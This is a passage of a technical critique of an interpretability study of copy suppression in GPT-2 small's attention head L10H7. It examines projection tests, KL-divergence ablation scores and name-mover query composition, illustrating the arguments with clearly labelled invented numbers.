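Projecting the query deletes the second term. The key can be split in the same way along the effective embedding of the source token.

The key test and the query test both use the two source tokens that L10H7 attended to most, excluding the beginning-of-text token, in each of the completions where the head helped most. Each test replaces one input with its projection, leaves the other unchanged, and records the change in attention to those tokens. Before the replacement, each token received an average of 0.21 of the head's attention, or about 42% for the pair.

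Attention to these tokens would probably fall however the experimenters changed the input, because the head attended to them most to begin with. Even scrambling the scores would lower their attention on average. Projecting onto the vector of an unrelated token would provide a useful baseline, showing how far attention falls when the kept direction is useless. McDougall and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so a fall shows only that the projection deleted something the head uses.

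### Results for the key

McDougall and colleagues concluded that the effective embedding does not faithfully capture the head's attention. They based this on the falls in the key test, which had a median of 0.09 and were at least 0.19 in the worst quarter of cases.

The median loss of 0.09 and the mean attention of 0.21 can describe different tokens, so their ratio, 43%, isn't necessarily the share of attention the head loses. The quartile is easier to interpret. Tokens in the worst quarter lost at least 0.19, and attention can't fall below zero, so each must have started with at least that much. Some of them may have lost nearly all of their attention.

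McDougall and colleagues then looked for a better vector to represent the source token. They ran the model on the same text but set every attention weight to zero except those to the token itself and to the beginning-of-text token. They recorded the residual stream just before L10H7 and called it the context-free residual state. For " love", this vector is the sum of:

- the token's embedding and its position vector
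- what the heads in layers 0 to 9 copy from " love" itself and from the beginning of the text
- the outputs of the MLPs in layers 0 to 9, which now receive only the items above

Heads can't copy anything from " fair" or " in" into this vector. The beginning-of-text token stays because heads often attend to it by default, and the small output they get from it is part of the residual stream in almost any text. The isolation may be imperfect. If the researchers set the weights to zero after the softmax, the remaining weights would still depend slightly on how many other words the softmax included.

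Projecting the real key onto this vector reduced the median fall to 0.06. Both versions of the key test keep only one direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the improvement comes from choosing a better direction.

The effective embedding stops after the first MLP, while the context-free state includes nine more layers of processing. L10H7 reads some of what those layers add. In a separate analysis of sentences with two names, McDougall and colleagues split the head's preference for one name over the other into a term for each pair of components, one writing to the query and one to the key. The first MLP was the most important component on the key side, but eight of the ten terms they plotted had a different key-side component, either an MLP in layer 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 or 7, or L0H1, an attention head in the first layer. The context-free state includes whatever these components write about the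 token when no other words are visible, and the effective embedding leaves it out.

The remaining fall of 0.06 has at least two possible causes. The real key contains information from the surrounding words, which the context-free run excludes. The context-free state also adds many outputs in fixed proportions. If the head responds strongly to one of these outputs and the real text contains more of it than usual, keeping only a single direction loses the excess.

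### Results for the query

McDougall and colleagues projected the query onto the unembedding vector of the attended token. If " love" was one of the two chosen sources, they kept only the part of the query along W_U[" love"] and recomputed the attention. They report "a lot of attention decrease in many cases". They plot the distribution of the changes, but neither version of the paper gives a median or quartile in the text. The plot supports the conclusion that the predicted token's direction alone is often not enough. Without a summary statistic, it is hard to say whether the query account does better or worse than the key account.

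The changes from projecting the key and from projecting the query aren't directly comparable. Projecting the key of " love" changes only the score of " love". Projecting the query changes the score of every source, because they all share the same query. Attention to " love" can then fall because its own score drops, because another source's score rises, or both.

The query bias may add to the fall, because projecting the residual stream doesn't change the bias. If the bias directs L10H7's attention to the beginning of the text, as Ran-Milo and colleagues found for GPT-2 small's heads on average, the projection lowers the attention score for " love" but leaves the score for the beginning of the text mostly unchanged.

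This example, with invented scores, shows how this can happen even when the kept direction matters most. The head attends from " and" in "All's fair in love and". The beginning-of-text token scores 4, all from the bias. The token " love" scores 5, with 3 from the part of the query along W_U[" love"] and 2 from the perpendicular component. The other five tokens each score 0.

With the full query, " love" gets 71% of the attention. If we keep only the query's component along W_U[" love"], the token's score falls from 5 to 3 and its attention falls to 25%. That component supplies most of the score, but without the other 2 points, " love" no longer scores higher than the beginning-of-text token.

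This can happen even if no individual part of the deleted vector is important. The perpendicular component covers 767 dimensions, and an average contribution of 0.0026 from each would add up to 2 points.

Attention to " love" falls further if the perpendicular component also lowers a competing token's score. Suppose the bias gives the beginning-of-text token a score of 5 and the perpendicular component subtracts 1, so that its total is still 4. Projecting the query removes the subtraction and raises the total to 5, so attention to " love" falls to 12% instead of 25%.

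The result also depends on whether McDougall and colleagues projected the query before or after GPT-2's rescaling step, which they don't specify for this test. If they projected first, rescaling would stretch the remaining part back to full length. In the earlier illustration, where the part along W_U[" love"] has a length of 5 out of 27.7, this would multiply its score by about 5.5. Every positive prediction of " love" would also produce the same query as in M, however strong the prediction was.

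If they kept the original scale, the query would stay short, and its length would still reflect how strongly the model was predicting " love". This would also make the widespread falls easier to explain, since a short query is small relative to a fixed bias. They did keep the original scale in a related experiment on sentences with two names.

### Keeping everything except the predicted token's direction

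The projection shows that the W_U[T] direction is often not sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, McDougall and colleagues deleted the part of the query along W_U[T] and kept the perpendicular component.

Removing the part of the vector along W_U[" love"] changes it much less than keeping only that part. If that part has a length of 5 out of 27.7, the remaining perpendicular component has a length of about 27.2, or 98% of the original. A large fall in attention after such a small change would be good evidence that the head uses that direction.

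McDougall and colleagues then plotted the two results against each other, with one point for each attended token. The horizontal axis gives the change in attention when only the unembedding direction remains, and the vertical axis gives the change when only the perpendicular component remains. The two changes were correlated, so the perpendicular component tended to matter more where the unembedding direction did.

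If L10H7 sometimes attended to a word for a reason unrelated to the prediction, keeping only the unembedding direction would destroy that attention, while keeping only the perpendicular component would preserve it. These cases would appear on the plot where the horizontal value is very negative and the vertical value is close to zero. Few points fall there, so McDougall and colleagues think it unlikely that the head has a fundamentally different reason for attending to tokens.

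The table below extends the invented example to five cases. In every case, the beginning-of-text token has a score of 4 and the five other tokens each have a score of 0. The last two columns show the attention that remains after each test.

| What draws the attention | Score from W_U[T] | Score from the rest | Attention with full query | Only W_U[T] kept | Only the rest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
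| The prediction alone | 5 | 0 | 71% | 71% | 2% |
| Both parts | 3 | 2 | 71% | 25% | 11% |
| Mostly another signal | 1 | 4 | 71% | 4% | 48% |
| Another signal alone | 0 | 5 | 71% | 2% | 71% |
| Both parts, weakly | 1 | 1 | 11% | 4% | 4% |

Only the case in which another signal acts alone, with changes of −0.70 and 0, falls in the region that would refute the paper's inference. A large cluster of points there would mean that the head often attends to words without using the prediction.

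The case where most of the score comes from another signal is harder to interpret. Four fifths of the score is unrelated to W_U[T], but deleting the prediction still lowers attention by about 24 percentage points, because the score of " love" drops to the same level as that of the beginning-of-text token. This puts the case at (−0.67, −0.24), outside the region that McDougall and colleagues checked. A nearly empty region is therefore good evidence against a second reason that works entirely without the prediction, but weaker evidence against one that usually works alongside the prediction and sometimes contributes more to the score.

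The correlation is weaker evidence than the empty region, because a token's starting attention limits how much it can lose. A token that starts with 11% of the attention can't lose more than 11 percentage points in either test, while a token that starts with 71% can lose much more in both. A sample that mixes the two kinds will show a correlation even if the two parts of the query are unrelated. This sample probably mixes them, because it includes the two most attended tokens in each completion, and the second may have received little attention. Dividing each change by the token's starting attention would remove much of this effect.

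Starting attention can't explain the empty region, though. Only tokens that began with a lot of attention could lose enough on the horizontal axis to land there, and McDougall and colleagues found that these tokens usually lost attention in the reverse test too.

Two other explanations would produce the same correlation, with different implications for the copy suppression account. In the first, a head that copies " love" forward writes both along W_U[" love"] and in other directions. When it copies more strongly, both parts of the query grow, and both carry information about the prediction. This would fit the account well, and McDougall and colleagues have some evidence for it from sentences with two names.

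In the second explanation, both parts of the score depend on the kind of word involved. A person's name, for instance, is likely to recur, so earlier heads often predict it again. If L10H7 also generally tended to attend to names when the text was about people, both parts would often be high together. The perpendicular component would then contribute to the attention without carrying information about which token the model is predicting. McDougall and colleagues write that they are not sure what this component represents.

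The results are hard to interpret partly because attention is measured after the softmax, where the effect of one point of score depends on the scores of all the other sources. Before the softmax, the contributions of the two parts of the query add up. Lee and colleagues use this property to attribute attention scores to particular features in two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Reporting the two score terms for each token in the L10H7 sample would show whether attention depends mostly on another signal or on both parts. The attention changes alone do not reliably distinguish these cases.

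The choice of completions also favours the paper's conclusion. The test used the 5% where L10H7 helped most, and 80% of a sample from this group had already met the paper's three conditions for copy suppression. If the head has a second function, it is more likely to show up in the other 95%, which include almost all of the completions where the head does harm. A stricter test would pick source tokens by how much attention they receive, whether or not the head improved the prediction, and then look for points in the same region of the plot.

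## Measuring how much of the head's effect the simple query account reproduces

A fall in attention matters only if it changes the model's predictions. Halving L10H7's attention to " love" changes very little where " love" has almost no chance of coming next, but it can change the top prediction where " love" is the leading candidate. McDougall and colleagues therefore also altered the head and measured how much the model's output changed. In their best-known ablation, which kept the head's real attention weights, the altered head reproduced 76.9% of the original head's effect. When they recomputed the weights from the predicted tokens' unembedding directions alone, the figure fell to 25%.

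### The measure

Both figures rest on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the normal model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, then

D_KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Each token's log ratio counts in proportion to pᵢ, so a change to a token the normal model considers unlikely hardly registers.

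McDougall and colleagues averaged this divergence over OpenWebText for two altered models. In one, they mean-ablated the head's direct effect, which gives D_MA. In the other, they ablated only part of the head, which gives D_CSPA, named after their main ablation. Then

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

A value of 100% means that the partial ablation left the predictions unchanged, and 0% means that it changed them as much as removing the head's direct effect did. The value is negative if the partial ablation changed them more than that.

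Here is an example with invented probabilities for the word after "All's fair in love and":

| Next token | Normal model | Head mean-ablated | Head partly ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| " war" | 60% | 45% | 56.25% |
| " love" | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| All others | 20% | 15% | 18.75% |
| KL divergence from normal | 0 | 0.0915 | 0.0070 |

The effect explained is 1 − 0.0070/0.0915, or 92%. But the partly ablated head lowers the logit of " love" by only 0.69, which is 71% of the 0.98 reduction from the normal head.

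The gap arises because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error in the logits. If an ablation keeps a fraction f of the head's effect on every logit, the effect explained is about 1 − (1 − f)². Keeping half gives 75%, and a score of 76.9% corresponds to keeping about 52%. This conversion is rough because real ablations don't shrink every logit change by the same factor, but the score still isn't the share of the head's effect that the ablation keeps.

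McDougall and colleagues average the divergences before dividing, so a few completions with large effects can dominate the result. Suppose that mean ablation causes a divergence of 0.2 on one completion and 0.002 on each of nine others, and that the partial ablation causes 0.02 on the first and 0.002 on each of the nine. The effect explained is 83% overall, although it is 0% on each of the nine. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to explain the head's effect where it matters.

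Finally, the score depends on what replaces the head's output when the head is removed. A different replacement would change D_MA and with it every percentage, but it wouldn't change which of two ablations of L10H7 scores higher on the same texts, because both share the denominator. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that score how much each part of a model's input matters. The ranking of these methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted parts.

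### KL divergence and loss

McDougall and colleagues chose the KL divergence over the model's loss because a value of zero has a natural meaning and because the KL divergence is linear in the altered model's log-probabilities. It also measures how much the head changes the output, for better or worse, whereas loss measures how useful the head is.

KL divergence can be close to zero even when removing the head changes the loss a lot. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.2% with the head and 0.1% without it. Removing the head raises the loss at that position by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that they had used KL divergence widely before they noticed this problem. When they compared the two measures on individual completions, they found more cases with a large change in loss and almost no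 KL divergence than the reverse.

They then computed the effect explained from the loss in two ways. CSPA scored 82% on the net version, which averages the changes in loss with their signs, and 45% on the absolute version, which averages their sizes.

The two scores can differ this much because L10H7 hurts predictions on almost as many completions as it helps. Suppose removing the head raises the loss by 0.50 on one completion and lowers it by 0.40 on another, while the partial ablation raises it by 0.25 and lowers it by 0.24. The average net change falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so the net score is 90%. The average absolute change falls only from 0.45 to 0.245, so the absolute score is 46%. The 82% figure is less informative because, in the net score, errors on completions where the head helps cancel out errors on completions where it hurts.

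McDougall and colleagues attribute the low absolute score to the many cases where the head isn't very useful. In the 1% of completions where the loss changed most, the absolute score was 73.3%. They also treat the loss results as worse than the KL results, but this is true only of the absolute score. The absolute score of 45% and the KL score of 76.9% may be more consistent than they seem, because the absolute change in loss is, to a first approximation, proportional to the error in the logits, while the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that error. An ablation that kept 52% of every logit change would score about 52% on absolute loss and 77% on KL, and the observed 45% isn't far from that.

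### The copy suppression-preserving ablation

CSPA deletes everything L10H7 does except what the copy suppression account describes. It treats the vector from each source, already scaled by its attention weight, separately. For one destination, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally up to layer 10 and record the vector that the head moves from each source.
2. Apply the logit lens at the destination, and rank the source tokens by how strongly the model is predicting each of them.
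3. Keep the vectors from the top 5% of sources and replace the others with their averages over many texts. This is the QK part.
4. Project each remaining vector onto the unembedding vector of its own source token.
5. Keep the projection if it is negative, so that it lowers the token's logit, and discard it if it is positive. Steps 4 and 5 are the OV part.
6. Send the result to the logits and measure the KL divergence from the normal model.

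In the running example, the model strongly predicts " love" at " and", so CSPA keeps only the part of the vector from " love" that points opposite to W_U[" love"]. It replaces the vector from " fair" with an average. If the head had also lowered the logit of " hate" while attending to " love", CSPA would remove that effect, except for the part due to the overlap between W_U[" hate"] and W_U[" love"].

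The two parts of CSPA can be run separately. The OV part alone explains 81.1% of the head's effect, the QK part alone explains 95.2%, and both together explain 76.9%. The OV part alone leaves 18.9 points unexplained and the QK part leaves 4.8, which add up to 23.7, close to the 23.1 left by the two together. About four fifths of the unexplained effect therefore comes from simplifying the head's output. Part of this loss probably comes from the suppression of close variants such as " prison" and " prisons", which a projection onto a single token's direction captures only in part.

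CSPA works best where the head has the largest effect. McDougall and colleagues sorted completions into 100 groups by how much mean-ablating the head changed the output. In the most affected group, CSPA explained 88.1% of the head's effect. The other 99 groups together must therefore fall below the overall figure of 76.9%.

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing describe repeatedly testing an ablation on OpenWebText, looking for cases where it missed behaviour that seemed to them to be copy suppression, and adjusting it until it captured all of them. CSPA has so few adjustable settings that it is unlikely to have fitted the quirks of particular texts. The greater risk is that the working definition of copy suppression grew to match what the head does. A small example is the 5% threshold, which keeps 30 sources at position 600 of a text, most of which the model can't be predicting in any ordinary sense.

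A high score also doesn't show that the deleted part of the head does nothing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores an explanation by its faithfulness, a ratio with the same formula as effect explained if performance is measured by KL divergence from the normal model. It also tests completeness by ablating the explained part and checking that what remains does no better than ablating everything. For L10H7, this would mean removing the copy suppression and keeping the rest of the head. McDougall and colleagues don't report this test, which would show directly whether the rest of the head has its own effect.

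### What the 95.2% tests

The QK part's score of 95.2% is weaker support than it appears for the claim that the query carries the prediction, because the QK part does not modify the query. It selects sources with the logit lens, which the researchers use to read the prediction, and keeps the head's original attention weights for those sources. McDougall and colleagues say that this filter is weaker than a projection based on the weights.

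The result shows that almost all of the head's direct effect passes through source tokens that the model is predicting more strongly than most other tokens in the text, but it doesn't show how the head finds them. In the invented case from the previous section, a signal outside W_U[" love"] draws 71% of the attention to " love". Because the model is predicting " love", the filter would keep that token and its full 71% of the attention. The QK part would then score very well even though the head's query didn't use the unembedding direction.

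The KL divergence also favors the filter, because it gives most weight to tokens that are likely to come next, and the filter keeps the sources with those tokens. For any head that mainly changes the logits of the tokens it attends to, deleting the other sources removes changes to unlikely tokens, which barely affect the KL divergence. The filter has this advantage even if the head doesn't detect predictions.

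That may partly explain why the ablation scores well on heads that do something else. As a check, McDougall and colleagues ran CSPA on every head in layers 9 to 11, once keeping only the negative projections and once keeping the positive ones too. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads scored above 50%. By the rough conversion above, a head reaches 50% if the ablation keeps only about 29% of its effect on the logits.

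A head can score roughly 50% without being a copy suppression head, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if such heads scored zero. The paper's central claim, that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9% of the head's role, treats the score as a share of what the head does. The other heads' scores make this hard to defend, since suppressing the tokens it attends to can't be half the role of a head that raises their logits. The ranking, in which the ablation fits L10H7 better than it fits any other late head, is better evidence than the percentage.

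In the 2023 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues respond to this problem by pointing to the query projection ablation, which they call a more destructive intervention. In the 2024 version, they describe work on such projections as ongoing and expect them to recover less for other heads. Neither version gives the other heads' scores.

### Recomputing the attention from the predicted tokens

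The query projection ablation replaces the attention weights and leaves the output side alone. For each source token T, it recomputes the attention score from the part of the query along that token's own unembedding vector:

s_T = (q · W_U[T]) / |W_U[T]|² × W_U[T]ᵀ W_QK k_T

Softmax then turns these scores into new weights, and the head moves its usual vectors with those weights.

The ablation uses a separate projection of the query for each source token, so " love" gets its score from the " love" direction, " fair" from the " fair" direction, and so on. This gives every token in the text the same chance to draw attention by being predicted. The projection that produced the falls in attention described earlier was slightly different, because all sources shared one reduced query.

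Apart from the rescaling step, q · W_U[T] in the formula is the logit that the logit lens gives T at the input to the head. The remaining factors depend on how well W_QK matches T's unembedding vector with its key, which the test on the weights examined. The simple query account therefore predicts every attention weight in the text, with each source token's score equal to its logit-lens logit multiplied by the strength of its match.

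With attention computed this way, the head recovered 25% of the KL divergence, which roughly converts to 13% of the real head's effect on logits. McDougall and colleagues say the project's main limitation is that they lack a deep understanding of the query input, and they cite this ablation as evidence.

The 25% is best compared with the 95.2%, because both ablations leave the output side unchanged. The 76.9% also reflects the effect of simplifying the output, which is unrelated to the query. The table lists each ablation's score and the approximate share of the logit changes it implies if the ablation shrinks them all equally.

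| Ablation | Attention weights | Output from each source | Effect explained | Implied share of logit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV part only | Real, all sources | Negative part along own unembedding | 81.1% | 57% |
| QK part only | Real, top 5% of sources | Unchanged | 95.2% | 78% |
| Full CSPA | Real, top 5% of sources | Negative part along own unembedding | 76.9% | 52% |
| Query projection, simple | Recomputed from W_U[T] | Unchanged | 25% | 13% |
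| Query projection, improved | Recomputed from related tokens, with fitted scale and bias | Unchanged | 61% | 38% |

Replacing the sources the researchers chose with those found by the head's supposed method lowers the recovered KL divergence by 70 percentage points. The paper's main text reports only that the query projection "did not recover as much KL divergence" as CSPA as a whole. The difference from CSPA's 76.9% is 52 points.

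However, the 70 points don't precisely measure what the query contains beyond the unembedding directions. The QK part can only remove sources, while the projection can also send attention to the wrong ones. If the recomputed scores put half the weight on a likely word that the real head ignores, the modified head suppresses that word, which adds to the divergence even if the right source keeps some weight. An account that captured much of the signal could therefore score close to zero.

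The beginning-of-text token may be a large part of the problem. The real head can put most of its attention on this token when no source token matches the query. In the recomputed version, the token's score depends on how strongly the model predicts it as the next token, which has no obvious connection to whether the head should be inactive. If it and six other tokens, none of which the model is predicting, all score near zero, each gets about 14% of the attention, and the head suppresses six words at a position where it would normally do almost nothing. McDougall and colleagues don't say how they treated this token or whether they kept the query bias, which would supply much of its score in a real run.

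They also say little about the keys. They write that the attention pattern uses only the unembeddings in the residual stream and "the exact key tokens present in context". If this means that each key holds its token's identity and nothing from its surroundings, some of the lost 70 points come from simplifying the keys, since replacing the key with the token's effective embedding had already lowered attention noticeably.

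### The improved version and its fitted numbers

McDougall and colleagues found that many of the simple version's worst failures involved proper nouns and similar words. L10H7 attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often in the real model as in the ablated one. They then made two changes.

The first widens the projection. The score for a source token T now uses the part of the query that lies in the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of T and all tokens counted as related to it, such as its plural or capitalised form. A prediction of " prisons" can then draw attention to " prison" in the text.

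The second adjusts the score of each token with two fitted numbers:

s′_T = a_T s_T + b_T

Each token T has its own scale a_T and bias b_T, which stay the same in every text. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this makes 100,514 fitted numbers, and McDougall and colleagues used separate texts for fitting and testing. The improved version recovered 61% of the head's effect.

Testing on separate texts guards against memorising particular passages, but it doesn't establish whether the fitted numbers represent something in the query. There are reasons to doubt that they do.

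The bias does not depend on the query. If b_T for " Adobe" is 3 higher than for other words, " Adobe" gets about 20 times the weight of another word with the same remaining score, whether or not the model is predicting it. Biases that favoured names would make the head attend to names more often, and the simple version's problem was that it attended to them too little. The test on the weights was evidence against a head that simply prefers prominent words, but the fitted biases reintroduce some of that preference. The beginning-of-text token also has a bias, so a single fitted number could restore a sensible default level of attention to it and account for part of the gain.

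The scale depends on the query but can make up for what the projection deletes. Changes in attention on text suggested that the perpendicular component matters more where the unembedding direction matters more. If the deleted part of the score is usually about as large as the part that remains, a scale of 2 restores the total. The ablation would then reproduce the head's attention well, even though half of the real score came from directions outside the projection. A good fit would therefore show only that attention tends to rise with the strength of the prediction, not that W_QK reads the prediction from the unembedding direction.

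The fitted numbers are still legitimate. McDougall and colleagues present the ablation as a study of how confident the model's predictions are and which types of token the head is more likely to suppress, and a per-token scale and bias are a natural way to include token types. But the 61% combines the effects of prediction confidence and token type. They don't report how much the biases would recover without any information from the query, or how much of the gain came from the related tokens alone. Without such figures, or the result of fitting the same scales and biases for an unrelated head, only the 25% directly tests the simple account, and the 61% is closer to an upper limit on what prediction strength and token identity can explain together.

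### Missed copy suppression or another function

After the improvements, the ablation still failed badly in 57 of 6,000 cases (about 1%), where the KL divergence from the normal model was at least 0.1. For scale, removing the head altogether in the invented example above doubled the probability of " love" from 20% to 40%, a divergence of 0.09. In 39 of the 57 cases, the real head attended most to a capitalised word.

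The two conclusions McDougall and colleagues draw from the improved ablation are in tension. They write that its limited recovery "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". In the next sentence, they argue from the capitalised words that the failures come from the projection missing cases where the head should copy-suppress, rather than from the head doing an entirely different task.

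The claim about other functions doesn't follow from the 61%, because the score falls whenever the recomputed attention is wrong. Suppose the model is predicting " Beijing", " Beijing" is in the text, and L10H7 finds it partly through a direction at right angles to the projected space. The head is then doing copy suppression as defined, but the ablation would still fail. The missing 39% includes cases like this as well as any where the head attends to a word for an unrelated reason, and the score can't separate them.

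The argument from capitalised words is better, but it uses the wrong comparison. McDougall and colleagues note that 39 out of 57, or 68%, is far above the share of capitalised words in ordinary English. But the head already favours names when it is active, as the ninefold difference suggests, and a large KL divergence is possible only where the head has a large effect. The 68% should be compared with how often the head's top source is a capitalised word among all completions where it has a large effect. If that share were also about 68%, the failures would have no special connection with names.

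Even if names are over-represented among the ablation's failures, that could be because the head follows a predicted name or because it tends to attend to names in general. Names often recur, so the ablation would fail in the same places either way. The perpendicular component raises the same difficulty. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know whether the model was predicting the name at that position.

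The 95.2% is weak as a test of the query, but it is some evidence for missed copy suppression. The filter deletes every source outside the 5% that the model predicts most strongly, so it would have done more damage if L10H7 often attended to names that the model wasn't predicting and changed the output noticeably by doing so. This evidence isn't decisive, because in a text of several hundred tokens the top 5% can include most of the prominent names, even ones with little chance of coming next. Suppressing a name that was already unlikely would also barely affect the KL divergence.

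There is some precedent for apparently separate functions turning out to be copy suppression. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* is a reproducibility study of what language models do when a statement in the text contradicts a fact they have learned. Its findings suggest that the attention heads that favour the factual answer do so through general copy suppression, by lowering the score of what the text has just said. This is evidence about what such heads do to the output in one kind of conflict, not about how L10H7's query finds a name.

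The 57 cases could give a more direct answer. For each one, the logit lens would show whether the word that drew the most attention was among the top ten predictions at the input to the head, as the paper's conditions for copy suppression require. The paper doesn't report how many of the failures meet this condition, or describe the 18 cases where the top source wasn't a capitalised word.

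## Tracing which earlier heads write the query

The projections on OpenWebText split L10H7's query into two parts, but they don't identify the components that write those parts. To find these components, McDougall and colleagues used a much narrower kind of text, for which other researchers had already worked out which heads make the prediction.

### Sentences with two names

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to finish a sentence that mentions two people, such as "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed the milk to". The right answer, " John", is the indirect object (IO). The repeated name, " Mary", is the subject (S), and its first occurrence is S1. The model makes its prediction at the last word, " to", so " to" is the destination in every experiment below.

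GPT-2 small gets this answer from the name mover heads that Wang and colleagues identified, which here attend from the last word to the IO name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces their list of roles, with L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 as name movers and L10H7 and L11H10 as negative name movers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce the name movers' attention to " Mary". L10H7 then attends to " John" and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the model's answer.

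All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so L10H0 can't affect L10H7. Of the three earlier heads, only L9H6 and L9H9 can contribute to L10H7's query, while L11H10 can receive input from all three. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when an earlier head's output affects a later head's query.

The sentences also control for a general preference for names. " Mary" is a name too, and it occurs twice, so a head that attended to all names equally would not favor " John". The key at S1 can't contain the information that " Mary" is the wrong answer either, because attention only looks backwards and " Mary" has not yet recurred at that point. The standard set of sentences varies the order of the two names, so any general preference for IO over S1 has to come from the query.

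### Matching a copied name through the weights

The earlier test on the weights used an unembedding vector as the query. In a real run, the query contains whatever the name movers write, which may be quite different. McDougall and colleagues therefore built a table for each pair of a name mover and a later head:

M = MLP0(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP0(W_E)

Here W_OV belongs to the name mover and W_QK to the later head. The entry for two names A and B comes from three steps:

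1. Take the effective embedding of A, which stands for what the name mover reads when it attends to A.
2. Multiply it by the name mover's W_OV to get the vector that the name mover writes at the destination.
3. Use that vector as the later head's query and the effective embedding of B as its key, and compute the attention score.

They did this for 141 names in GPT-2's vocabulary, then ranked each diagonal entry, where A and B are the same name, against the other 140 entries in its column. A median rank near 1 means the later head attends to names the name mover has copied, a median near 141 means it avoids them, and unrelated weights would give about 71.

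| Later head | Role | Median rank with L9H6 or L9H9 as the name mover |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative | 1 |
| L11H10 | Negative | 1 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 136–138 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 138–139 |
| L11H6 | Backup | 138 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 141 |

Among the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11, only the two negative heads had medians close to 1. The next lowest was 30, for L11H0.

Backup heads start to copy the IO name when a researcher removes the name movers. The table suggests that the name movers' output normally makes these heads attend less to the copied name, so removing it lets them attend to that name and copy it. L11H9 fits this explanation less well, since its median was 39 with one name mover and 106 with the other. Still, the same vector makes the negative heads attend more to a name and several backup heads attend less to it, so the method doesn't produce a median of 1 for every late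 head.

Ranking within columns measures something slightly different from the earlier test, which ranked within rows. A column fixes the source name and compares the queries that different copied names would produce, whereas softmax compares different sources for one query. A name that produces an unusually long query vector can distort a column ranking, but a name that attracts attention whatever the query can't. With 141 fairly similar tokens, the two rankings probably agree for most names.

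This result shows that the name movers' output is a suitable query for finding the copied name. It doesn't show which part of the output makes it suitable, because the vector in step 2 includes both the component along W_U[A] and the component perpendicular to it. The test also leaves out the rest of the residual stream, which could strengthen or cancel the name movers' signal.

### Removing the name movers' signal

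McDougall and colleagues next tested how much of the preference for IO depends on the name movers in a real run. They replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' query with the name movers' output on sentences of a similar form with three unrelated names, and left the rest of the query unchanged. They subtracted the attention to S1 from the attention to IO and averaged the result over sentences.

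The remaining difference was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. McDougall and colleagues describe both heads as attending equally to the two names, and conclude that this "fully explains copy suppression" in the IOI task. That description is accurate for L11H10, but L10H7 still attends to IO eight percentage points more, so something else in its query favours IO a little. They don't report the difference before the edit, so it is hard to say what share of the preference remains.

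A head passes this test if it attends equally to the names, so one that gave each name 20% of its attention after the edit would pass even though it would still suppress " John" noticeably. The replacement output comes from other sentences about people, so it probably still contains whatever the name movers write when they copy any name. The test therefore removes only information specific to the sentence, such as which name comes next.

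A graded version of this experiment shows how L10H7 responds to a weaker signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used 300 pairs of IOI sentences that were identical except that the two names had changed places. In each pair, they moved the output of L9H6 and L9H9 gradually from its normal value towards its value in the partner sentence. They measured the position with a number λ:

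- At λ = 1, the two heads have their normal output.
- At λ = 0, their output is halfway between the two sentences and doesn't favour either name.
- At λ = −1, their output is the one from the partner sentence, which favours the wrong name.

At each value of λ, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later head contributes to the logit margin between the right name and the wrong one. A negative contribution means that the head works against the right answer. They then fitted a straight line,

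contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the name movers and γ is the slope. For L10H7 the slope was −0.886, so taking the name movers from normal to neutral reduces the head's opposition to the right answer by about 0.89 logits. The next steepest slope, −0.127 for the backup head L11H2, was about a seventh as large.

The straight line matters because removing a component gives only one data point, which can't distinguish a head that switches its behaviour when a signal disappears from one that responds in proportion to the signal. L10H7 is closer to the second, so its suppression grows with the strength of the name movers' output, much as the copy suppression account predicts. But the line is only an approximation. When Ahmad and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict held-out measurements at λ = ½ and λ = −½, two of the 40 predictions missed by more than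 two standard errors, both for L10H7. Beyond λ = −1, the responses of most heads levelled off.

Ahmad and colleagues also computed from the weights alone how strongly the two name movers' output feeds into each later head's queries, keys and values. Across the ten heads they studied in layers 10 and 11, the strength of the query link had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of γ, compared with about −0.25 for keys and values. This is good evidence that the name movers act on these heads through the query, although ten heads in one model are a small sample. The measure also gives only the overall strength of the link, so it doesn't show whether the signal lies along W_U[IO].

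In these experiments, the name movers can also affect L10H7's query indirectly, because the layer 9 MLP processes their output and contributes to the query. Some of the slope of −0.886 may therefore come from the MLP's output rather than directly from the name movers' vectors.

Erramilli (2026) reached a compatible result in *Mechanistic Tomography* by changing several groups of heads at once and testing whether their effects add up. Among three pairs of groups in the IOI task, the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers improved predictions on held-out interventions the most. We would expect a sizeable interaction if the effect of the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, depends on the signal they receive from the name movers.

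### Splitting the score between two names

None of the experiments so far separates the part of the name movers' output along W_U[IO] from the rest. For this, McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between L10H7's scores for the two names:

Δs = qᵀ W_QK k_IO − qᵀ W_QK k_S1 = qᵀ W_QK (k_IO − k_S1)

Here q is the query input at the last word, and k_IO and k_S1 are the key inputs at the two names. The difference determines how the head divides its attention between them. After softmax, the ratio of the two weights is e raised to the power of Δs. (GPT-2 first divides every score by 8, the square root of the length of its short query vectors, which doesn't affect how the difference breaks down.)

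Because Δs is linear in q and in k_IO − k_S1, it is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side and a key-side component. McDougall and colleagues found that the biases had no large effect on Δs.

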